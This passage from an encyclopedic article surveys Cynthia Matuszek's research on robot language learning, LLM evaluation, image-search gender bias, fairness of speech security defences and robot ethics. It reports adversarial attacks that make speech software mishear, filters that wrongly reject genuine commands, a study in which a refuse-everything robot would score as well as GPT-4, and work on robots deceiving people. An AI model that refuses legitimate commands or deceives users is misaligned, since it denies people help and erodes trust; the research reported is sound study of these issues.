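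The amount of data seems to have mattered more. Raw speech scored slightly higher than transcripts in the large groups but lower in the small ones. A robot that must learn from a few conversations with its owner is closer to the small groups. The two tests do not prove the fairness benefit, and Kebe and colleagues called their labelling of speakers preliminary.

### Virtual reality

Recordings of people describing photographs don't show how people behave around a robot. Studies with real robots do, but they are expensive, and other researchers can't easily repeat them without the same machine and room. In 2019, Murnane, Breitmeyer, Matuszek and Engel proposed making such studies easier to reproduce with virtual reality and photogrammetry, which builds three-dimensional models from photographs. A volunteer wearing a headset can talk and gesture to a simulated robot while software records the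 speech and gestures.

The lab later trained robots with data from simulated encounters. In the abstract of her talk *Robots, Language, and Environments*, Matuszek links this work to a second aim, making robotics research affordable for groups that have not usually taken part in it. People may speak and move differently when no physical robot is present, so a system trained in simulation still needs testing on a real robot.

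### Grants and awards

In 2018, the magazine *IEEE Intelligent Systems* named Matuszek one of "AI's 10 to Watch", its list of promising researchers early in their careers. (One speaker biography wrongly credits the list to *IEEE Spectrum*.)

Matuszek's largest individual award was a CAREER grant, which the US National Science Foundation gives to early-career faculty. UMBC announced it in April 2022, and it was worth nearly $550,000 over five years. She planned to collect a large set of spoken language from a demographically varied population, then teach robots to understand it by combining speech with data from cameras and other sensors. The stated aim was to create training methods that let robots interact with people in "equitable, accessible ways".

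The accent results show why such a dataset would be useful. The 2021 recordings came from whoever took the job on Mechanical Turk, and team members guessed the speakers' backgrounds by listening. A study that recruited people from particular groups and asked them about their backgrounds could separate the effect of accent from that of a bad microphone. The 2021 dataset was finished before the award, which is scheduled to run until about 2027.

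The NSF had supported the lab's work before then. The Pillai paper, the dataset paper and *Bridging the Gap* acknowledge six NSF grants between them, which, judging by their numbers, appear to date from about 2016 to 2020. Some may have belonged to co-authors. The Air Force Research Laboratory and DARPA, the US military's research agency, also supported the dataset. In 2024, according to UMBC, the Army Research Laboratory gave Matuszek and her colleague Timothy Finin a grant for a workshop on military units that combine people and machines.

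### Language models and documents

Some of Matuszek's most recent papers do not involve robots. With Michael Majurski, she worked on how to test whether a large language model (LLM), a neural network trained on large amounts of text, knows a specialised subject. Public tests go out of date quickly because their questions can end up in the next model's training data, and paying experts to write a new test for every field is impractical.

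Majurski and Matuszek (2025), in *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*, use language models to write tests for other language models. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published the paper in 2026. A person supplies a document, such as a textbook, and a program divides it into sections. A model lists the topics in each section, then writes a question on each topic, with the correct answer and a justification. Other models answer the questions without seeing the document. The method relies on the fact that writing a question from a document is much easier than answering it without the document.

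To check the method, Majurski and Matuszek took passages from 12 existing datasets that had questions written by people. They compared how a range of models scored on those questions and on the generated ones. The two tests ranked the models in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.91. The correlation between the scores themselves was lower, at 0.74, and models did slightly better on the generated questions. The method is therefore more reliable for choosing between models than for estimating how well any one of them would score on human-written questions.

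The check relied partly on language models. A model had rewritten most of the human questions so that they made sense without the passage, which may have made them more like the generated ones. A model also graded the quality of the new questions. The prompts called for difficult questions, but one example in the paper requires only the year in which the French navy defended a fortress. The method is cheap, though, at about $16 for a typical run with the most expensive model.

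A second line of work came from Ryan Barron, a doctoral student of Matuszek's who also worked at Los Alamos National Laboratory and had helped with the speech dataset. LLMs sometimes invent facts and sources, which is dangerous in fields like law. One remedy is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program first looks up relevant passages and the LLM then answers from them.

Barron, Eren and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Legal Knowledge and AI*, built such a system for the law of New Mexico, covering 265 sections of the state constitution, 28,251 sections of statutes and 15,799 court cases. It finds passages in two ways. A vector store represents each passage as a list of numbers, so the program can find text with a similar meaning even if the wording is different. A knowledge graph records explicit links, such as which cases interpret a statute. A question about due process could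 lead to the clause in the constitution, then to cases about that clause and the statutes those cases affect.

The graph also groups documents by topic, which the program discovers by non-negative matrix factorisation. It starts with a table, X, that records how important each word is in each document, and looks for two smaller tables whose product is close to it:

X ≈ W × H

W gives the weight of each word in each topic, and H gives the weight of each topic in each document. No entry can be negative, so the program must describe each document as a sum of topics, which makes the topics easier to interpret. To choose the number of topics, the program repeats the calculation on slightly altered copies of X and looks for a number that keeps producing the same topics. It can then divide each topic into subtopics in the same way.

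*Trustworthy Domain-Specific AI for Structured Knowledge Retrieval and Reasoning* (Barron, 2025), a dissertation Matuszek supervised, extends the approach to cybersecurity, materials science and healthcare, and adds a method for predicting missing links in the graph. Barron reports better retrieval and fewer invented answers. One of the legal tests compared five language-model set-ups on only 25 questions, so it could reveal only large differences.

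Like Cyc, the knowledge graph stores explicit relations that a program can follow, but Barron's software builds it from existing documents, so it includes only what those documents contain.

These projects differ greatly from the lab's earlier research. In Majurski's and Barron's work, "grounded" means based on a document, whereas it used to mean connected to something a robot could see. But these are two students' projects, one of them closely tied to Los Alamos, and Matuszek has not abandoned robotics. In the abstract of the talk *Language as a Mechanism for Interactive Robot Learning*, Matuszek asks how robots can safely use LLMs and what biases those models might bring.

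## Stereotypes, fairness and robot ethics: studies and stated views

Matuszek studied how robots might harm people before she published anything on teaching robots language. In *A Spotlight on Security and Privacy Risks with Future Household Robots* (2009), Denning, Matuszek and colleagues tested three robots that were on sale in 2008. Two, a home surveillance robot and a toy "spy", had cameras and microphones and could join a home's wireless network. The team found that outsiders could detect these two and, in some circumstances, intercept sound and video from inside the house. The third, a remote-controlled toy, sent no video but could pick up a set of keys.

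A secure home network would have prevented most of these problems. Denning and colleagues doubted that owners would always set one up correctly, so they also wrote design questions for manufacturers. In a university press release, *Household robots do not protect users' security and privacy, researchers say* (2009), co-author Tadayoshi Kohno said he was less worried about robots "turning evil" than about bad people using them. Matuszek wanted buyers to check a robot's privacy protections as they would check a toy for small parts or lead paint. The team considered the risks fairly small at the time but expected them to grow as robots became more common.

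Matuszek's later papers deal with harm that technology can cause without anyone breaking into it. Image searches can misrepresent who does a job, speech software can work better for some groups than for others, and a robot can cause harm through what it says.

### Women and men in image search

According to Pacific Standard's *Image Searches Misrepresent Women in the Workplace*, Matthew Kay of the University of Washington was watching research talks when he began to wonder where speakers found their pictures and what message the pictures conveyed. He, Matuszek and Sean Munson, also at Washington, ran four experiments on these questions.

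For *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations* (2015), Kay, Matuszek and Munson downloaded the top 100 Google images for each of 96 occupations. Three paid workers labelled the gender of the people in each picture. The team dropped occupations with unclear results, such as firefighters (often dark silhouettes) and hairdressers (often pictured with a client), and compared the results for the remaining 45 with US employment figures.

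The pictures were fairly close to reality, but women were somewhat underrepresented. For an occupation that is half women, the team's model predicts that about 44% of the people pictured will be women (the paper rounds this to 45%), with a margin of error from 39% to 48%. The results also seemed to exaggerate stereotypes, so that mostly male jobs looked even more male, though the evidence for this was weaker (p = 0.06, just short of the usual standard). Both effects add men to the pictures of mostly male jobs, but they roughly cancel out for mostly female jobs.

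In the second experiment, workers rated how the pictures portrayed people, using adjectives such as "professional", "competent" and "inappropriate". They rated pictures of the gender that dominates a job as slightly more professional and less inappropriate. The team called the extreme case "the sexy construction worker problem", because many of the women in hard hats were plainly models. The ratings alone can't show whether the pictures were worse or the raters were biased against people in unexpected jobs.

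In the third experiment, the team rearranged the pictures into sets of eight with different proportions of men and women. Participants chose one picture for an imaginary business presentation and rated how well the set matched the occupation. They were more likely to choose a picture of the gender that dominates the job, even after the team controlled for how professional or strange each picture looked. They also preferred sets that fitted the stereotype. Male and female participants chose in much the same way.

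### How far the pictures changed people's estimates

The fourth experiment tested whether search results change what people believe. Participants first estimated the percentage of women in various occupations, and their answers were quite accurate. Two weeks later, they looked at an altered set of pictures for the same occupation, chose one, and immediately gave a new estimate. The team fitted this equation to the answers, with all percentages written as numbers from 0 to 1:

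new estimate = 0.074 + 0.803 × first estimate + 0.070 × share of women in the pictures

Someone who first said 30% would be expected to say about 31% after seeing only men and 38% after seeing only women. The average shift of about 7% reported in the paper is the difference between these two extremes. Changing the pictures from a quarter women to half women would raise the estimate by less than two percentage points.

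The effect is therefore real but small, and the experiment did not test whether it lasts. Kay and colleagues suggest that repeated exposure could have a larger effect, but their data cannot confirm this. They base the suggestion on cultivation theory, which holds that what people see on television gradually shapes their view of the world. The study covered only one search engine and only US participants, and it did not establish whether Google's ranking or the web pages caused the imbalance.

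The team said search companies could keep or exaggerate the stereotypes, match the real proportions, or show men and women equally, but did not recommend an option. Matching the real proportions would require only small changes, while showing equal numbers might make the results seem worse to users, at least at first. In a 2015 University of Washington press release, Munson said he hoped designers would be aware of the consequences and make "conscious choices around them".

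### What later audits found

Later studies of image search found similar problems, though not always large ones. Valley News reported on a Pew Research Center analysis of more than 100 occupations. Men also tended to appear higher on the page, with the first man typically in the second picture and the first woman often not until the fourth. *Campaigning through the lens of Google* (2025) covers searches for candidates in the 2023 Swiss federal elections. Women were about 39% of the people in the pictures, which the researchers considered a rather small bias. Even searches for female candidates returned as many men as women.

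Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) found in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* that online media show women as younger than men across occupations, although US census data show no systematic age difference between working women and men.

Many people now generate a picture instead of searching for one. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) cites the 2015 study as part of the background, since online pictures make up much of the training data for image generators. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025) found much the same pattern as Kay's team. Across 75 professions, the share of men in generated pictures closely followed US employment figures (correlation 0.87). But the generators overrepresented men by about 12 percentage points in stereotypically male jobs, while the difference from real employment in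 stereotypically female jobs was small enough to be chance.

Some gaps are much larger than any in the 2015 averages. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) compares several generations of image generators, using 100 pictures for each occupation and model. Women are 48% of scientists in the US figures but were 1% to 18% of the scientists in the pictures, depending on the model. In *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026), Midjourney drew a woman for only 11 of 67 occupations when the prompt did not mention gender. Official figures exist for eight of those 11, and women hold most of the jobs in seven.

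*The Digital Mirror* (2025) compared pictures from two image generators with Finnish employment figures. For occupations with roughly equal numbers of men and women, 48% of Ideogram's pictures showed women, compared with 3% of those from DALL·E 3, an older OpenAI model. Such a large difference suggests that developers have considerable control over the gender balance of the pictures.

### Do security defences protect everyone equally?

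A speech recogniser can treat people unequally even if it never shows a stereotype. The lab's earlier work compared how well robots learned from speakers with different accents. In *Measuring Equality in Machine Learning Security Defenses*, Richards, Raff and Matuszek (2023) asked whether protecting a system from attack creates new gaps between groups.

These attacks make small, deliberate changes to a recording so that the software mishears it. Researchers usually judge a defence by its average success, which can hide poor results for a minority. Richards and colleagues imagine a factory robot that rejects any command it flags as a possible attack. If nobody tests it on varied speakers, it might keep rejecting genuine commands from young men with Indian accents.

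The team used two collections of short spoken words whose speakers had reported their own age, gender and accent. In AudioMNIST, 60 people say the digits, and the same people appear in the training and test data. Common Voice Clips has many more speakers, and some in the test data may not appear in the training data. The team trained 40 models on each collection, with various combinations of defences, and discarded 21 that did no better than guessing.

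Adversarial training, a common defence, adds attacked recordings to the training data. It was associated with smaller gaps in protection between age groups and between accent groups on AudioMNIST, but with larger gaps for age, accent and gender on Common Voice. A defence that is fair on a device trained for one household might therefore be unfair in a public building. These findings are correlations across a few dozen models, and some of the correlations are weak, so they are a reason to test each system rather than a general rule.

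The second part of the study compared two ways of rejecting suspicious recordings. Neural rejection rejects a recording that looks too different from the training data. Randomised smoothing makes many copies of the recording, adds random noise to each, and rejects the recording unless one interpretation is clearly ahead. The table gives the results for Common Voice, where no recording was an attack, so every rejection was a mistake. The scores are roughly the share of recordings rejected, averaged over a range of security settings.

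| Measure | Neural rejection | Smoothing, worst result | Smoothing, best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All speakers | 0.337 | 0.116 | 0.001 |
| Largest gap by gender | 0.014 | 0.069 | 0.002 |
| Largest gap by age | 0.101 | 0.119 | 0.004 |
| Largest gap by accent | 0.273 | 0.178 | 0.003 |

Accent caused the largest gaps. With smoothing, the gaps shrank as the number of noisy copies rose from 10 to 10,000, and 1,000 copies were enough to beat neural rejection on all three. Richards and colleagues therefore recommend such methods, although the extra copies take more computing.

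That recommendation needs a further test. At its best setting, smoothing refused almost nobody, so the gaps between groups were bound to be small. A system that accepted every recording would treat all groups equally but offer no protection. The study did not measure how many real attacks each method would have caught, which the team left for future work.

The results are also relevant to Matuszek's CAREER award, which funds collecting speech from a more varied population. With smoothing, accent groups with more training data tended to face fewer mistaken refusals, but with neural rejection, the amount of data from a group made almost no difference. More varied recordings may therefore not be enough if a security filter then rejects some speakers.

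### The risks of a robot that talks

In 2023, *Communications of the ACM* published *Voice in the Machine*, a column by Tom Williams, Matuszek, Kristiina Jokinen, Raj Korpan, James Pustejovsky and Brian Scassellati. Its main argument is about trust:

1. People are more inclined to trust and obey a machine that has a body.
2. They are more inclined to see a machine as intelligent and human-like if it can talk.
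3. They will therefore tend to trust a talking robot more than its abilities justify.
4. This trust can extend to moral questions, so the robot can change what people consider acceptable.

For example, if someone makes a sexist remark and the robot responds weakly, people nearby may conclude that the remark was not serious. A careful response could lead them to the opposite conclusion.

Smart speakers and chatbots already talk to people, but Matuszek and her co-authors argue that combining speech with a body creates a risk of overtrust well beyond that of a smart speaker. The first two premises make this plausible, but the column does not measure how much greater the risk is.

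The column also says that people tend to assign a gender and race to a voice, so a "neutral" robot may be impossible. Giving service robots female voices can reinforce the idea that such work is for women. A robot can also see and hear what happens in a home and repeat it to somebody else, so a private conversation could get out without anyone breaking into the system. This adds to the danger Matuszek studied in 2009. Among other responses, the column suggests that researchers may need to push for regulation requiring designs that respect privacy.

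The column recommends that robotics researchers avoid using LLMs to generate what a robot says. LLMs are fluent but often inaccurate or inappropriate, and the column argues that their fluency makes all three problems worse. Hand-written replies can contain stereotypes too, and a robot limited to them may be much less useful, but designers can check a limited set of replies in advance, which they can't do with everything an LLM might produce. The column also questions whether every robot needs to make small talk.

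### Language models as scarecrows

*Scarecrows in Oz*, by Williams, Matuszek, Ross Mead and Nick DePalma (2023; published in 2024), allowed a larger role for LLMs. Its argument starts from an existing practice in human-robot interaction (HRI), the study of how people and robots communicate and work together. In a "Wizard of Oz" experiment, a hidden person does a job that the robot cannot yet do, such as transcribing speech, so that researchers can study something else, such as how people react to the robot's gestures.

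Williams and colleagues argue that an LLM can fill in for a missing part in the same way. They call such a stand-in a "Scarecrow", after the character in *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* who has no brain. Their example is a robot system that needs a semantic parser, the kind of program Matuszek had worked on as a doctoral student. Setting one up can require students to learn a difficult grammar formalism before they start their research, and prompting an LLM instead could spare them that work.

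Williams and colleagues argue that the risk of using an LLM in a robot depends on its task. An LLM that talks freely with users might produce hate speech, but one that only translates instructions into formal logic has little or no opportunity to do so. They therefore say researchers should decide separately for each part of a robot whether to use an LLM. They still warn that putting ChatGPT directly on a robot to talk to people "may be a recipe for disaster".

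The main scientific objection is that other researchers may be unable to repeat an experiment if a company changes or withdraws the model. Williams and colleagues respond that HRI researchers already accept human stand-ins, who are also inconsistent and hard to explain. The comparison is fair for a short experiment but less reassuring for a finished product, where a temporary part could easily become permanent because it works well enough.

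Williams and colleagues say researchers should report the exact model, version and prompts, explain why they used an LLM, and describe the ethical risks and how they reduced them. Researchers should also state whether the LLM is temporary and, if so, what it would take to replace it. Williams and colleagues accept that an LLM may sometimes be the best permanent solution. Matuszek, Williams and colleagues (2025) returned to the subject with a larger group. By then, researchers were using LLMs for robot vision, planning and manipulation, often as Scarecrows, but still had no settled view of how best to include them.

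### Can a language model tell when to refuse?

For *GPT-4 as a Moral Reasoner for Robot Command Rejection*, Wen, Ferraro and Matuszek (2024) wrote eight short scenarios in which someone asks a robot to do something inappropriate. For example, a student asks a robot teacher for an exam answer, and a pharmacist asks a robot to dispense medicine that a patient has already received.

GPT-4 ranked five possible replies to each request. One agreed, one refused without giving a reason, and three refused by citing the robot's role ("a good teacher will not give their students answers"), the context ("I'm proctoring an exam"), or both. The team used GPT-4-0613, a 2023 version of the model, so the results may not apply to current models.

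GPT-4 always ranked a refusal first, and it ranked agreement last in seven of the eight scenarios. In the pharmacy scenario, it instead ranked last the reply that a good teammate doesn't help another teammate dispense medication, which is sensible because that reason is false.

The team then gave each of 100 people one of the scenarios, and 81 thought the robot should refuse. Some of the others said a robot should obey people whatever the request. Participants also chose the most important of three reasons for refusing, and only 36 chose the same one as GPT-4, about as many as guessing would produce. When people wrote their own replies, they most often mentioned the context, while GPT-4 tended to include the role as well.

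Even so, 80 of the 100 rated GPT-4's preferred reply as appropriate or highly appropriate. The average rating was 4.21 out of 5 among people who wanted the robot to refuse and 3.37 among those who wanted it to obey. Whether participants agreed with GPT-4's reason made no clear difference to their ratings. Wen and colleagues suggest that people may be tolerant of any relevant reason, or that the robot's explanation may have persuaded them. The second possibility would support the warning about trust in *Voice in the Machine*, but the experiment can't distinguish between the two.

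Wen and colleagues concluded that LLMs might serve as a "first line of defence" for spotting bad commands, but advised against relying on LLMs to explain why an action is wrong or presenting them as authorities. The first conclusion goes somewhat beyond the evidence. Every scenario involved a request that the team considered inappropriate, so a program that refused everything would have done just as well, even though it would be of little use in a robot. The participants also read about an imaginary robot rather than talking to a real one.

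Another 2024 study, *What Should a Robot Do?*, suggests that obvious cases are easier. It compares how people and LLMs judge robots that deceive someone. The two largely agreed when the risks were high, both putting safety first, but differed when the risks were low. Wen later worked with Hanson, Briggs and colleagues on *Stealing Is Wrong… and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully*, which examines which reason a robot should give when a request is both wrong and beyond its abilities.
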